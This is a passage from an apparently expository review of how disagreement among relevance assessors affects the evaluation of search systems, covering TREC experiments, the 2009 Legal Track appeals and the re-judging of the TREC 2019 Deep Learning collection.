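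The calculation fails if the shifts tend to point the same way. If the correlation between the shifts on any two topics is r, the standard deviation of the mean becomes

0.10 × √((1 + 49r) / 50)

With r = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.046, more than three times as large, and the chance of a reversal rises to about 26 per cent. More topics would hardly help, because even with 5,000 the standard deviation would be 0.045.

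The worst case is a change of judges that shifts the gap between two systems by the same amount on every topic. Suppose X is good at finding leaflets and Y is good at finding clinical studies, and hospital doctors replace people like the daughter as judges. If this moves the gap by 0.04 in Y's favour on every topic, X's lead of 0.03 becomes a deficit of 0.01, however many topics there are.

In one simulation in the re-analysis, software changed the author's judgments at a fixed rate, regardless of where the systems had ranked the documents. This cut many systems' scores by half or more, but all the systems lost similar amounts, so the mean tau with the ranking from A's real judgments was 0.91 to 0.92. In a second simulation, the chance of a change depended on how highly the systems as a group had ranked the document. The scores were much closer to the real ones, but tau fell to between 0.85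 and 0.87, because documents that many similar systems had found were more likely to end up as relevant, which favoured conventional systems over unusual ones. Real assessors in TREC-4 did not disturb the ranking this much, so the second simulation probably exaggerates the effect, but the results show that the pattern of disagreement can matter more than the amount.

Leniency can do more damage than strictness for a similar reason. The re-analysis cites a 2010 experiment in which Ben Carterette and Ian Soboroff simulated "conservative" and "liberal" assessors, and only the liberal ones disrupted the ranking. TREC-4 authors accepted about 8 per cent of the pool. At that rate, a pool of 1,000 documents contains 80 relevant ones. An assessor who wrongly rejects a tenth of those loses 8, while one who wrongly accepts a tenth of the other 920 adds 92, so more than half of the documents she accepts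 are wrong.

### Earlier tests

Voorhees was not the first to get this result. Saracevic's 2008 review describes five earlier experiments:

| Experiment | Questions | Sets of judgments | Methods compared | Agreement between judges | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton, 1968 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 30% | none |
| Cleverdon, 1970 | 42 | 4 | 19 | not reported | small (correlations of .92, .92 and .94) |
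| Kazhdan, 1979 | 60 | 2 | 7 | not reported | none, with one exception |
| Burgin, 1992 | 100 | 4 | 6 | 40% | no noticeable difference on average |
| Wallis and Thom, 1996 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 48% | changed |

Lesk and Salton had eight students or librarians write questions about library and information science and judge all 1,268 abstracts in a collection against them. Each then judged abstracts for six questions that someone else had written. The three search methods ranked in the same order under the writers' judgments, the other judges' judgments, the union of the two and their intersection. Three methods can be ordered in only six ways, so this was a fairly easy test to pass. Cleverdon's 19 indexing methods and Voorhees's 33 and 74 systems could have changed order in far more ways.

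Kazhdan compared one expert's judgments of electrical engineering papers with those of a group of thirty. Burgin used the cystic fibrosis collection, which has four sets of judgments, made by the people who wrote the questions, other researchers, postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Despite the judges' different relationships to the subject, the retrieval methods' average results were much the same with each set. But Burgin found many noticeable differences on individual questions. A researcher with one of those questions could have been better off with a method that did worse on average.

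Wallis and Thom's result is the exception, and the averaging argument can explain it. With only seven questions, a standard deviation of 0.10 per question becomes 0.038 in the mean, which is enough to reverse the order of two methods with similar scores. The methods they compared had similar scores under all three sets of judgments. Their judges agreed more often than Lesk and Salton's, so low agreement alone cannot explain the reversal.

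### When the standard changes

In TREC-4 and TREC-6, Voorhees changed the judges but kept the question much the same. The ranking of systems is less stable if the judges look for something else. For TREC-9, she asked assessors to grade web pages for 50 topics as not relevant, relevant or highly relevant, and to name the best page or pages. Some systems were better at finding highly relevant pages, and others at finding relevant pages in general. This result is compatible with her earlier conclusion, although Saracevic says the two contradict each other. Replacing one assessor with another of the same kind produces shifts in both directions, whereas counting only the highly relevant pages favours the same systems on topic after topic.

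The TREC-9 experiment had a separate problem with small numbers. The three assessors agreed on the best page only 34 per cent of the time. *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* (Voorhees, 2001) reports that scores based on the best page varied widely between assessors, and recommends discounted cumulative gain (the DCG in nDCG), which also gives some credit to the other relevant pages.

The choice of standard matters a good deal because TREC's was lenient. In 2002 Eero Sormunen had nine master's students rejudge 5,271 documents from 38 TREC-7 and TREC-8 topics on a four-grade scale. They called 25 per cent of TREC's relevant documents not relevant and another 36 per cent only marginally relevant, and gave the remaining 39 per cent a higher grade. They also rejected nearly everything that TREC had rejected. Most of the disagreements were therefore in the same direction, which suggests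 that the two groups set different thresholds for relevance. Counting marginal documents is sensible for someone who must find everything on a subject, but someone who will read three documents is better served by the stricter standard and could prefer a different system.

Peter Bailey and colleagues tested other kinds of judges in 2008, on 33 topics from TREC's 2007 Enterprise Track. According to Palotti and colleagues' summary of the results, tau was 0.96 on one measure and 0.94 on another when other experts replaced the experts who had written the topics. It fell to 0.73 and 0.66 when the judges were neither experts nor topic writers. At 0.66, the two rankings order 17 per cent of the pairs of systems differently.

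Palotti and colleagues found a similar split in a collection of health searches. The queries imitated searches by people looking up their own symptoms, such as "itchy lumps skin", and five paid medical students made the official judgments. When the researchers replaced one paid student's labels with another's, tau stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 13 of the 66 queries had a second paid judge, so the labels for the rest did not change.

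The researchers then replaced all the official labels for 44 of the queries with labels from either unpaid medical students or laypeople. They ranked the systems by precision in the first ten results, mean average precision, and rank-biased precision, which gives results less weight the further down the list they appear.

| Judges who replaced the paid students | Precision in first ten | Mean average precision | Rank-biased precision |
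|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid medical students | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Laypeople | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Random labels | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

When systems were ranked by mean average precision, the unpaid students' judgments reproduced the official ranking hardly better than random labels did. Carelessness may be part of the reason, since the students worked in class, under time pressure and without training on the software. But Palotti and colleagues also noticed that the students had judged pages against the words of the query. The official judges had a description of the patient's condition and were supposed to judge whether a page pointed to the correct diagnosis. A page about itchy lumps in general would match the query but might not point to the correct diagnosis. Haste is not the whole explanation, because the laypeople showed a similar tendency even though they had training and as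 much time as they wanted.

In a smaller example, one paid student graded pages on differential diagnosis, which help a doctor tell similar conditions apart, as somewhat relevant, and another graded them as not relevant. If each student applied their own rule consistently, neither was careless, and each one's judgments would favour systems that suited that student's rule.

### Harter's objection

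Voorhees's experiments supplied much of the evidence that Harter had found missing in 1996, at least for comparisons of systems' average performance. But his complaint that such studies leave out real users also applies to hers, because no assessor in TREC-4 needed the documents for anything except judging them.

In her slides, Voorhees accepts much of the case against test collections. She lists several assumptions behind them: that topical similarity can stand in for relevance, that the user's need does not change, that one document's relevance doesn't depend on the others, and that a single set of judgments represents the user population. She replies that test collections are for comparing systems, so differences between judges matter only if they change the comparison, and she saw no evidence that they did. She also argues that the method works, because many techniques that did well in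 the laboratory later improved systems in use.

This is a strong defence of test collections as laboratory tools, but she sets strict limits on it. She calls absolute scores meaningless because they change with the assessor, and says that nobody should compare a TREC-7 score with a TREC-8 score. Her statement that there was no evidence of an effect is out of date, because Bailey's and Palotti's results are evidence that replacing a whole group of judges can change how systems compare, at least when the new group knows less or judges by another standard.

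Her experiments showed that the average ranking of many systems over about 50 topics barely depends on which trained assessor judges each topic, but not that the individual labels were right. If Topic 219 has one correct set of labels, at least two of the three sets must be wrong, and we can't tell which from the ranking of systems. Whether individual labels are right matters more when developers use them for training.

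A system can also have a reliably higher average score and still be worse for some users. Suppose four in five people who search for drug interactions are relatives and the rest are doctors. A new system that raises the relatives' scores by 0.05 and lowers the doctors' by the same amount improves the average by 0.03. The doctors would be worse off however many assessors confirmed that improvement.

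*Predicting relevance based on assessor disagreement* (Demeester, Aly and colleagues, 2015) treats an assessor's grade as a prediction of whether a user would find the document relevant. It uses documents judged by two assessors to estimate how often such predictions are right. If the second assessor accepts 60 per cent of the documents that the first put in the top grade, a top grade is worth 0.6 instead of 1. If the second accepts 5 per cent of those that the first rejected, a rejection is worth 0.05 instead of 0. A system then gets partial credit for documents that some users would probably want.

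The method depends on the assessors' ability to put themselves in the users' position, at least on average, and Demeester and colleagues admit that this is not obvious in practice. Two doctors who agreed with each other would produce confident estimates, but only of what doctors want. If the assessors did represent all the users, the estimate would describe a user drawn at random. With four relatives for every doctor, the warfarin leaflet would then get most of the credit and the study of bleeding rates very little.

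## The TREC 2009 Legal Track: difference of opinion or error

In TREC-4, nobody ruled on who was right when assessors disagreed about a document. The Legal Track, a part of TREC devoted to searches in lawsuits, appointed lawyers to do so. Its 2009 results are the strongest evidence that much disagreement over relevance is error.

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can send the other a request for production, a demand for documents of a certain kind. The recipient must find and hand over every document the request covers, except privileged material such as confidential legal advice. Lawyers call the documents a request covers "responsive", which here means relevant. A senior lawyer decides what the request covers, hired reviewers read the documents, and then the senior lawyer certifies to the court that the result is complete and correct, as far as a reasonable effort allows.

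Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues (2009), in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, describe how the organisers imitated this process. They took 569,034 emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and invented a securities fraud case with seven requests. For each request, one senior lawyer, the Topic Authority, decided what counted as relevant. The track then had four steps:

1. Eleven teams, eight of them commercial, chose requests to work on. They could question the authority for up to ten hours per request before submitting a list of the emails they thought relevant.
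2. Reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. They followed written guidelines, drawn largely from what the authority had told the teams. Two professional review firms handled three requests, and 48 volunteers, mostly law students, handled the other four.
3. The teams saw the reviewers' decisions and could appeal.
4. The authority ruled on each appeal without knowing which team had made it. If nobody appealed, the reviewer's decision stood.

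### Two hypotheses

*Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) tested two explanations for the disagreements between reviewers and authorities. If the criteria were ambiguous, a careful reader should usually be able to argue either side. If reviewers had made mistakes, there should usually be only one reasonable answer. Maura Grossman, a lawyer who had been the authority for one of the requests, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, expected the evidence to favour ambiguity.

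The reviewers assessed 49,285 documents. Teams appealed 2,976 of the decisions, and the authorities upheld 2,652 of the appeals, or 89 per cent. For each request, Grossman and Cormack sampled up to 50 decisions that the authority had changed to "relevant" and up to 50 changed to "not relevant". One of them read each document alongside the request and the guidelines, and judged whether the authority was clearly right, clearly wrong, or had made a decision on which informed, reasonable people might disagree.

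| Authority's ruling | Clearly right | Arguable | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Not relevant | 89% | 3% | 8% |

Some of the reviewers' mistakes are hard to defend. For a request about the destruction or retention of documents, a reviewer rejected an email in which an employee wrote "I'll be shredding 'till 11am". For another request, about fantasy football, a reviewer rejected the message "You owe $80 for fantasy football. When can you pay?"

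An arguable message in the same set was mostly about a television show, but its sender teased the recipient for watching "that manly Monday night Football". As Grossman and Cormack (2012) explain in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, the guidelines excluded jokes about football unless they mentioned a specific player, team or game, and it is debatable whether Monday night's broadcast is a specific game.

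One volunteer, assigned to find documents about a type of commodity deal, misunderstood the task and marked 64 per cent of a batch as relevant, compared with an average of 9 per cent for other batches. Some of those documents were about football. Hedin and colleagues suspect that the volunteer was judging against all seven requests at once, and they discarded the batch.

The 2012 article also shows why low agreement does not prove there is no right answer. Eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and judged without a ruler which were taller than wide. They gave nine different sets of answers, and one pair agreed on only 12 per cent of the letters. Height and width differed by more than 5 per cent in every drawing, so a ruler would have settled each case. The best participant was right 96 per cent of the time and the worst 48 per cent.

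### The authority reads ten documents again

An authority's rulings were the closest thing to a fixed standard of relevance, and Grossman and Cormack also tested one authority. Cormack had checked 100 rulings that Grossman made in that role. He thought one was clearly wrong and nine were arguable. Grossman then reread these ten documents in random order, without seeing the earlier decisions. She clearly repeated her ruling on five, reversed it on three and called the other two arguable. One of the reversals concerned an email about deleting spare copies of credit approval lists, which could count as destroying documents or as tidying up.

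Cormack had picked out the most doubtful rulings, so five out of ten is not her general rate of consistency. However, Grossman saw a clear answer for all but one of the nine documents he had judged arguable. The estimate that about 5 per cent of the overturned decisions were arguable therefore depends on who classified them.

### How strong is the evidence for error?

The way documents were selected could have biased the result in either direction. The track oversampled documents that the teams disagreed about, the teams chose which decisions to appeal, and Grossman and Cormack studied only successful appeals. They point out that each stage favoured controversial documents, which should have made arguable cases easier to find. But teams that had asked the authority questions could guess which appeals would succeed, and the safest decisions to appeal were the reviewers' obvious mistakes.

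Grossman and Cormack also assume that teams mostly agreed with the decisions they did not appeal. Figures from Hedin and colleagues make this doubtful. The teams' lists conflicted with the reviewers' decisions about 21,000 times, counting a document once for each list that conflicted, and the teams appealed only 18 per cent of these conflicts. They made no appeals for five of the 24 lists. In many cases, a team may have looked again and realised that its own software was wrong, but other mistakes by reviewers probably went uncorrected. Hedin and colleagues considered the results for one request unreliable for this reason.

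The study was not independent either, as Cormack and Grossman admit. Cormack's team at Waterloo had appealed against 1,492 decisions, half of all those appealed, so the two were often checking whether his team had been right. They hid the earlier decisions when Grossman reread her ten documents, but report no such precaution for the main sample. They published the documents so that others could check.

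These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they don't account for the shredding email. Even if half of the clear-cut verdicts were wrong, the reviewers would still have made more than a thousand plain mistakes.

Grossman and Cormack estimate that the reviewers were right about 95 per cent of the time, but a reviewer who rejected every document would have matched the final labels 90 per cent of the time. The authorities rejected 29 per cent of the 5,386 documents that reviewers had accepted. According to the 2012 article, the teams' scores changed dramatically after the appeals. In Voorhees's experiments, errors could cancel out over about 50 topics, but the Legal Track scored each request separately.

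### Error against a standard and dispute over the standard

The reviewer who rejected the shredding email made an error, because the request and guidelines clearly covered it. When two lawyers disagree about what the guidelines should cover, rereading the email will not settle the dispute, because it is about the standard itself.

The TREC Legal Track left the standard of relevance to the authority, and its *Interactive Task Guidelines* (2009) told authorities to consider legal strategy as well as subject matter. Reading a request broadly makes it less likely that the other side will complain about missing documents, but more likely that the client will hand over damaging documents it could arguably have withheld. Choosing between a broad and a narrow reading is therefore a value choice, and a lawyer for the requesting side would probably choose differently.

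Another arguable email was a question about where the company should store its original guarantees. The request mentioned "retention" of documents, so a broad reading might include this email and a narrow one might exclude it. Once the authority has chosen a reading, a reviewer can misjudge the email, but the email's contents don't determine which reading the authority should choose.

Teams could appeal a decision only if it conflicted with the authority's guidance, so they could not challenge the guidance itself. Each request had only one authority. The study therefore shows that many reviewers failed to apply a standard, but not how often two authorities would have set the same standard. A detailed standard leaves less room for legitimate disagreement, which may partly explain why later research on preference data reached the opposite conclusion.

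### Seven review teams without an agreed standard

In *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, Barnett and Godjevac describe a company that tried to choose a supplier by having five document review firms judge the same 28,209 documents. It compared their judgments with those of its outside lawyers and, when no clear winner emerged, with those of a second law firm. The company decided that neither law firm was accurate enough to serve as the standard, and the trial ended without a winner.

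All seven teams had received about three hours of training on the case and the same written instructions. They judged each email together with its attachments and agreed unanimously on 43 per cent of these groups, calling 9 per cent relevant and 34 per cent not relevant. Among the groups that at least one team called relevant, the overlap was only 13 per cent. Pairs of teams agreed on 75 per cent of all groups on average, with kappa between 0.34 and 0.70.

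Barnett and Godjevac think that relevance is a matter of degree and that each reviewer draws the line in a different place. The strictest team accepted 23 per cent of the groups and the most lenient 54 per cent, but this difference in strictness does not fully explain the disagreement. If all the teams had ranked the documents in the same order and differed only in their cut-offs, they would all have accepted the strictest team's 23 per cent and rejected the 46 per cent that the most lenient team rejected. They would therefore have agreed on 69 per cent of the groups, but they actually agreed on 43 per cent.

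The other 26 percentage points must have other causes. Each team had between six and 17 lawyers, who may have used different cut-offs from one another, but slips like those in the Legal Track probably account for some of the gap. Without an agreed standard, nobody can measure how much of it is due to slips.

### Assessors who contradict themselves

A single assessor can also be inconsistent. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (2011), Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson searched older TREC collections for pairs of nearly identical documents that had been judged separately for the same topic. Among pairs with at least one document marked relevant, the assessor had marked the other not relevant in 15 to 19 per cent. In one web collection, the figure rose to 24 per cent when they also counted differences between "partially relevant" and "highly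 relevant".

At least one label in each of these pairs must be wrong unless the assessor's standard changed, which it may have. In TREC-6, an average of 133 other documents came between the two members of an inconsistent pair, compared with 32 for a consistent pair. Inconsistent pairs were farther apart in all five groups of collections, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Scholer and colleagues suggest that assessors forgot their criteria or gradually changed them.

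Assessors were more consistent if they had seen a similar document since first judging a document, perhaps because it reminded them of their earlier decision. They also tended to repeat the label they had given the previous document, which is harder to explain as a considered change of mind.

Longer instructions helped little, if at all. The first 100 TREC topics averaged 60 words, at least twice the length of later ones, but assessors still contradicted themselves on 13 per cent of pairs. The order of the documents may matter more. The Waterloo team's judgments for TREC-6 were inconsistent on only 8 per cent of pairs, compared with 16 per cent for NIST's. The Waterloo team judged ranked search results, which tend to put similar documents close together, while NIST's assessors judged documents in order of identification number.

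### Resolving disagreements by discussion

Researchers can ask the judges to explain themselves to each other instead of appointing an authority. *Some independent agreements and resolved disagreements about answer‐providing documents* (O'Connor, 1969) used this method with two specialists, who compared 82 documents with 30 questions about their own field, documentation. They judged whether a reader could infer an answer to the question from the document. Working separately, they both said yes to 32 question-document pairs and disagreed about 48, an overlap of 32/80, or 40 per cent. This is close to the figures Voorhees reported for TREC-4.

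The two specialists then discussed their 48 disagreements and resolved all of them. The one who had said yes began by stating the answer and pointing to the passage that supported it. In 34 cases the other came to agree after seeing a passage or connection they had missed, or another possible meaning. In the other 14 they settled on no because one of them had misread the document, neither could explain how the answer followed, or they agreed that they didn't know enough about the subject.

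Two people can agree on a wrong answer, and one may simply give way to the other. But the specialists gave reasons that someone else could check, and the experiment shows that every disagreement can be resolvable even when overlap is 40 per cent. O'Connor thought this was better than treating relevance as subjective and closed to rational discussion.

His judges also had a more specific task than deciding whether a document was on the right subject. In *Relevance disagreements and unclear request forms* (O'Connor, 1967), he had argued that requests for documents "about" a subject and requests for documents that answer a question can both be unclear in form, and he had worked out more exact meanings for each. He was more doubtful about judging whether a document meets a scientist's need for information. If that means information that will help the scientist's work, he wrote in *Final Report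 on Contract Nonr N00014-67-A-0370-0002* (O'Connor, 1970), one must ask "according to whom?", since scientists often disagree about which problems to work on and how.

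## TREC Deep Learning 2019 judged again

When TREC opened its Deep Learning Track in 2019, the unclear requests that had troubled O'Connor became ordinary test material. The topics were queries from the logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A typical one, "do goldfish grow", has no narrative to explain who was asking or why. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new assessors judge the track's passages to test whether changing assessors still has little effect on how systems rank, as Voorhees had found for TREC-4 and TREC-6.

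### Short queries and rankers that learn

*Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers built the collection. Participants searched 8.8 million short passages for answers to 200 queries. NIST picked 52 queries that were neither too easy nor too hard for the submitted systems, then dropped those with fewer than three relevant passages or too many to judge properly. The remaining 43 are therefore not a random sample of what people ask Bing.

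One NIST assessor judged each topic, using four grades:

| Grade | Name | What the passage offers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | the exact answer, in a passage devoted to the query |
| 2 | Highly relevant | some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material |
| 1 | Related | the right subject but no answer |
| 0 | Irrelevant | nothing to do with the query |

On its *TREC 2019* data page, NIST warns researchers to count "related" passages as not relevant when reducing the grades to two. However, nDCG still gives those passages a little credit.

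The topics in Voorhees's experiments came with narratives that averaged about 65 words by Parry and colleagues' count, and in TREC-4 the main assessor had written the topic. In the 2019 collection, nobody could ask the person who typed the query what they meant. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, call experts who wrote the topic "gold standard" judges, other experts "silver", and people who are neither experts nor topic writers "bronze". By that scheme, the 2019 collection has no gold judges, and the official assessor has no special knowledge of what the searcher wanted.

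The search systems had changed as well. BM25, a standard formula from the 1990s, scores a passage by the query words it contains. A neural ranker is a network trained to predict how relevant a passage is to a query. Some neural rankers learn from labels. The track supplied about 503,000 training queries with 533,000 labels, so most queries had one passage marked as relevant and none marked as irrelevant. Other rankers learn by distillation, which means they are trained to imitate another model's scores. With either method, a ranker can learn the idea of relevance behind the labels or scores it was trained on.

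### Two new assessors for each topic

Parry and colleagues recruited eight academics who work on information retrieval and assigned two to each of the 43 topics. The pairs judged every passage that NIST's assessor had graded 1 or higher, and a sample of those graded 0. Each person judged about 1,125 passages, so the pairs covered roughly 4,500 of the 9,260 in the official file. They had NIST's definitions of the grades but could not see the grades its assessors had given. They could look up unfamiliar subjects in a search engine, which the researchers had chosen to avoid exposing them to the official labels. Each person wrote their own narrative for each query.

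In a pilot on ten topics, the assessors struggled to distinguish "relevant" from "highly relevant". Those from outside the United States found some American topics hard. One query, "dog day afternoon meaning", could be about the phrase or the film *Dog Day Afternoon*.

In the full study, the overlap between the NIST assessor and the two new ones was 0.15 when all three had to choose the same one of four grades. That figure is not comparable with the 0.36 that Parry and colleagues list for Voorhees. With two grades, the overlap was between 0.45 and 0.48, which is the range to compare with older studies. Even this comparison may overstate agreement in the new study, because Parry and colleagues define overlap as common judgments divided by all judgments. This seems to include passages that everyone rejected, which the older measure leaves out.

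The two new assessors agreed with each other more than with the NIST assessor. On two grades, their overlap was between 0.71 and 0.89. Some of the gap arises because adding a third person can never raise the overlap. Kappa, which compares people in pairs, shows a smaller gap, with values of 0.28 to 0.31 when the NIST assessor is included and 0.34 to 0.47 for the new assessors alone. Both new assessors were academics who followed the same instructions, and they probably shared a stricter idea of what counts as an answer, since they tended to lower NIST's grades.

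They also gave a higher grade, usually 1, to 13 per cent of 800 passages that NIST had graded 0. At that rate, they would have raised the grades of about 600 of the passages they never saw. Parry and colleagues expected that leaving these passages out would make little difference to nDCG, which depends mostly on the top few results, but it keeps the new label files closer to the official one than a full re-judging would have.

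### Two queries and their imagined askers

The assessors' narratives explain some of the disagreement. One query was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy". Cerebral palsy affects movement, and dysarthria is difficulty speaking caused by poor muscle control. One assessor imagined someone whose sibling had cerebral palsy and who wanted to know how the condition would affect the sibling in future. The other imagined a medical reader who knew the terms and only needed to know which types of dysarthria are connected with cerebral palsy.

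The second assessor rejected nearly every passage, while the first used the grades in about the same proportions as the assessors as a whole. Their agreement on the topic was hardly better than chance (kappa = 0.06). They could have disagreed this much without either misreading anything. A gentle explanation of dysarthria would help the sibling but waste the clinician's time, and either could have typed the query.

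Kappa was 0.08 on the query "is cdg airport in main paris", although the two assessors imagined almost the same searcher. Both thought the searcher wanted to know how far Charles de Gaulle airport is from Paris, or how long the journey takes. They agreed that a perfect passage would state this briefly and that any mention of distance or travel time deserved grade 2. They disagreed about grade 1. One accepted passages about fares and other details of the journey, while the other required passages to at least place the airport in relation to Paris. Many passages stated only that the airport was near Paris, and one assessor judged these related while the other judged them irrelevant.

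The two assessors needed a rule for near misses. A narrative that said "the searcher is a traveller" would not have helped, because both already assumed it. Oddly, neither seems to have taken the query literally. Someone who only wanted a yes or no might have been satisfied with "near Paris".

Nine passages went from irrelevant under NIST's assessor to perfectly relevant under a new one. Some of these answered the question but never named its subject. A passage that says "they" keep growing answers "do goldfish grow" only if the reader knows that "they" are goldfish. Some of the new assessors rejected passages that did not make sense alone, while others filled in the missing word. The organisers could have settled this either way with one sentence in the instructions.

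### What fixed narratives changed

Parry and colleagues then tested narratives directly. They took three queries on which agreement had been low, medium and high, and wrote two narratives for each. Half of the assessors judged the passages by one narrative, and the other half judged the same passages by the other.

The results were mixed. From the low-agreement query to the medium-agreement one, kappa rose by 24 per cent under one set of narratives and by 46 per cent under the other. From the medium-agreement query to the high-agreement one, it fell by 8 per cent under one set and rose by 19 per cent under the other. In several cases, people agreed well even when they followed different narratives. Parry and colleagues read the figures as evidence that a fixed narrative reduces ambiguity, but they also conclude that the query's wording causes the most disagreement, whatever the narrative.

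The second conclusion fits the numbers better. All the percentages compare one query with another, and all three queries had narratives. Measuring the effect of a narrative would require comparing agreement on the same query before and after adding it, ideally for many more than three queries. The older collections also give reason to expect only a modest effect, because their topics had far more explanation and assessors still disagreed about a large share of the documents. A narrative can rule out the clinician or the sibling, but someone must still decide how much information a passage needs to count as relevant.

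### The ranking of systems

Despite all this, the order of the systems changed little. Parry and colleagues mixed the three sets of labels at random 10,000 times, as Voorhees had done, and the mean tau with the official ranking was 0.897, about the same as the figure they list for her study. Some of that agreement arises because the mix includes NIST's own labels. With only the new assessors' labels, tau was 0.879, meaning that about 6 per cent of the pairs of systems were in the opposite order.

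Craswell and colleagues had already cautioned that tau can mislead in comparisons like this, because TREC usually attracts some very good systems and some very poor ones, and the good ones beat the poor ones whoever judges. In 2019 the official nDCG@10 (nDCG for the first ten results) ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. A researcher choosing between two recent rankers cares about a much narrower range of scores, where the order was less stable. When one ranker used a large language model and the other was a different kind of neural network, changing the assessors often reversed their order even though their scores were well apart.

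Word-matching systems such as BM25 hardly moved in the ranking. The biggest and most variable changes were among systems that used large language models or learned from their output. Runs that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reorder BM25's results dropped significantly, but GPT-4o runs were steadier when they started from the results of ColBERT, a neural search system. RankZephyr, a smaller model that learned from a large language model's rankings, often moved up, so learning from a language model is not enough to explain a fall.

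### People scored as search systems

A system gets an nDCG of 1 only by reproducing the official assessor's order of preference. Parry and colleagues looked for a more realistic upper limit by treating their assessors as search systems. They sorted each topic's passages by the new grades, best first, and scored the resulting list against NIST's labels. In the warfarin example, the daughter's ideal ranking scored 0.82 by the doctor's grades.

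The human list scored 0.81 when Parry and colleagues averaged the two new assessors' grades, 0.79 when they took the higher grade for each passage, and 0.76 when they took the lower. The best search systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. The human list was clearly ahead over the first hundred results, which contained 86 per cent of the relevant passages, compared with 67 per cent for the two best language-model systems. Part of that lead comes from the experiment's design, because the pool the new assessors judged already contained every passage NIST's assessor had accepted.

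From this, Parry and colleagues argue that a score above 0.81 may be a warning. If two careful people who read the same query reach only 0.81, a system that scores 0.90 is predicting the NIST assessor's judgments better than other people can. It may have learned her reading of these 43 queries, and a searcher who read them differently would gain nothing from the improvement. They knew of no system that had passed the limit. In November 2026, *Decision Models as Rerankers* still used the collection and reported 0.771 for Microsoft's Decision 1, ahead of commercial rerankers from Voyage and Cohere. Those systems reordered BM25's top 100 passages, a weaker starting point than ColBERT's, so the scores do not show that progress has stopped.

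### Other ways to beat a human assessor

The argument assumes that the gap between 0.81 and 1 consists of differences in interpretation. Some of it is probably error, which a system can avoid without learning any assessor's peculiarities. Suppose that each passage has a correct yes-or-no label and that two assessors are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent of passages. A system that is always right will agree with either of them on 90 per cent, exceeding the human limit because it makes fewer mistakes.

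A system might also be better than one academic at predicting what most people mean by a query. An academic who has never heard of *Dog Day Afternoon* may take the query to be about hot weather. A ranker trained on half a million queries has a good chance of returning results about the film. If NIST's assessor also recognised the film, the ranker's advantage over the academic comes from learned associations that would help ordinary searchers.

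*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) later used the new grades to look for mistakes in the official ones. It had a language model score the passages and picked out the quarter of NIST's grade 2 and 3 passages with the lowest scores. All 14 rerankers it tested also tended to rank these passages below the other relevant ones. Parry's assessors, who knew nothing about the scores, gave grade 2 or 3 to only 2.7 per cent of the low-scoring passages, compared with 40.1 per cent of the other passages in those NIST grades. That quarter includes 209 of the 697 passages that NIST's assessors had called perfect.

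When a language model, 14 rerankers and two new readers all doubt a "perfect" passage, it is reasonable to guess that the first assessor made a mistake. But she may have had an unusual searcher in mind, which would also explain why everyone else rejected the passage. Schmidt and colleagues call these passages candidates for error and do not estimate an error rate. The 40.1 per cent also reflects how much stricter the new assessors were in general, even on passages that nobody else had reason to doubt.

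Another of their results bears on whether language models have merely learned NIST's labels. Among pairs of passages with different NIST grades, the new assessors put 76 per cent in NIST's order and the model 82 per cent. The model also matched the new assessors' order on 84 per cent of the pairs that they separated. If it had merely learned NIST's labels, it should have matched NIST's order noticeably more often than the new assessors' order. The comparison with the new assessors probably favours the model slightly, because people with only four grades leave many passages tied. These results cover one model and are not evidence about the GPT-4o runs that fell.

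For those runs, Parry and colleagues suspect position bias. A language model that ranks a batch of passages tends to be influenced by their initial order, and BM25 provides a worse order than ColBERT. RankZephyr's developers trained it to resist this bias, which is consistent with its better results. But both calculations use the same ranked list, one with NIST's labels and the other with the new ones, so position bias could lower a run's place under the new labels only if it favoured passages that NIST's assessor rated more highly than the academics did. RankZephyr's improvement is only indirect evidence that the bias had this effect.

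A language model may also have memorized NIST's labels, since the queries and labels have been public for years and may have been in its training data. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) includes a test with queries that nobody had seen before May 2025, partly because of similar concerns about familiar benchmarks. A model that had memorized NIST's labels would score worse under new ones, as would a model whose developers had tuned it to the benchmark.

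Finally, with only 43 topics, the human score of 0.81 has a margin of 0.05 either way, so it can't be distinguished from the best systems' 0.78 to 0.80. Schmidt and colleagues compared 14 rerankers, which make 91 pairs, and found statistically significant differences in only 14 pairs with NIST's labels and 25 with the new assessors' labels. Neither set of labels showed a significant difference between any two of the five rerankers that ranked highest by the language model's scores. This is enough reason to stop announcing winners on the collection, even if nobody has overfitted to it.

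### When a collection wears out

Age alone does not make a test collection unreliable. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, ran neural systems on a collection from TREC-8, in 1999, and had TREC assessors judge the documents that the old pools had missed. Most were not relevant, and tau between the system rankings before and after the new judgments was above 0.99. This does not conflict with Parry's study, because they added missing labels without changing the old ones, and nearly complete labels can still represent one person's reading.

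The Deep Learning Track's 2021 collection failed much sooner, for another reason. *Too many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) reports that the collection had so many relevant documents that assessors ran out of time before finding an adequate sample, and systems could easily get the maximum score on many topics. As a provisional remedy, the paper recommends defining "relevant" to reflect the ranking one wants. For the dysarthria query, that would mean choosing between the sibling and the clinician.

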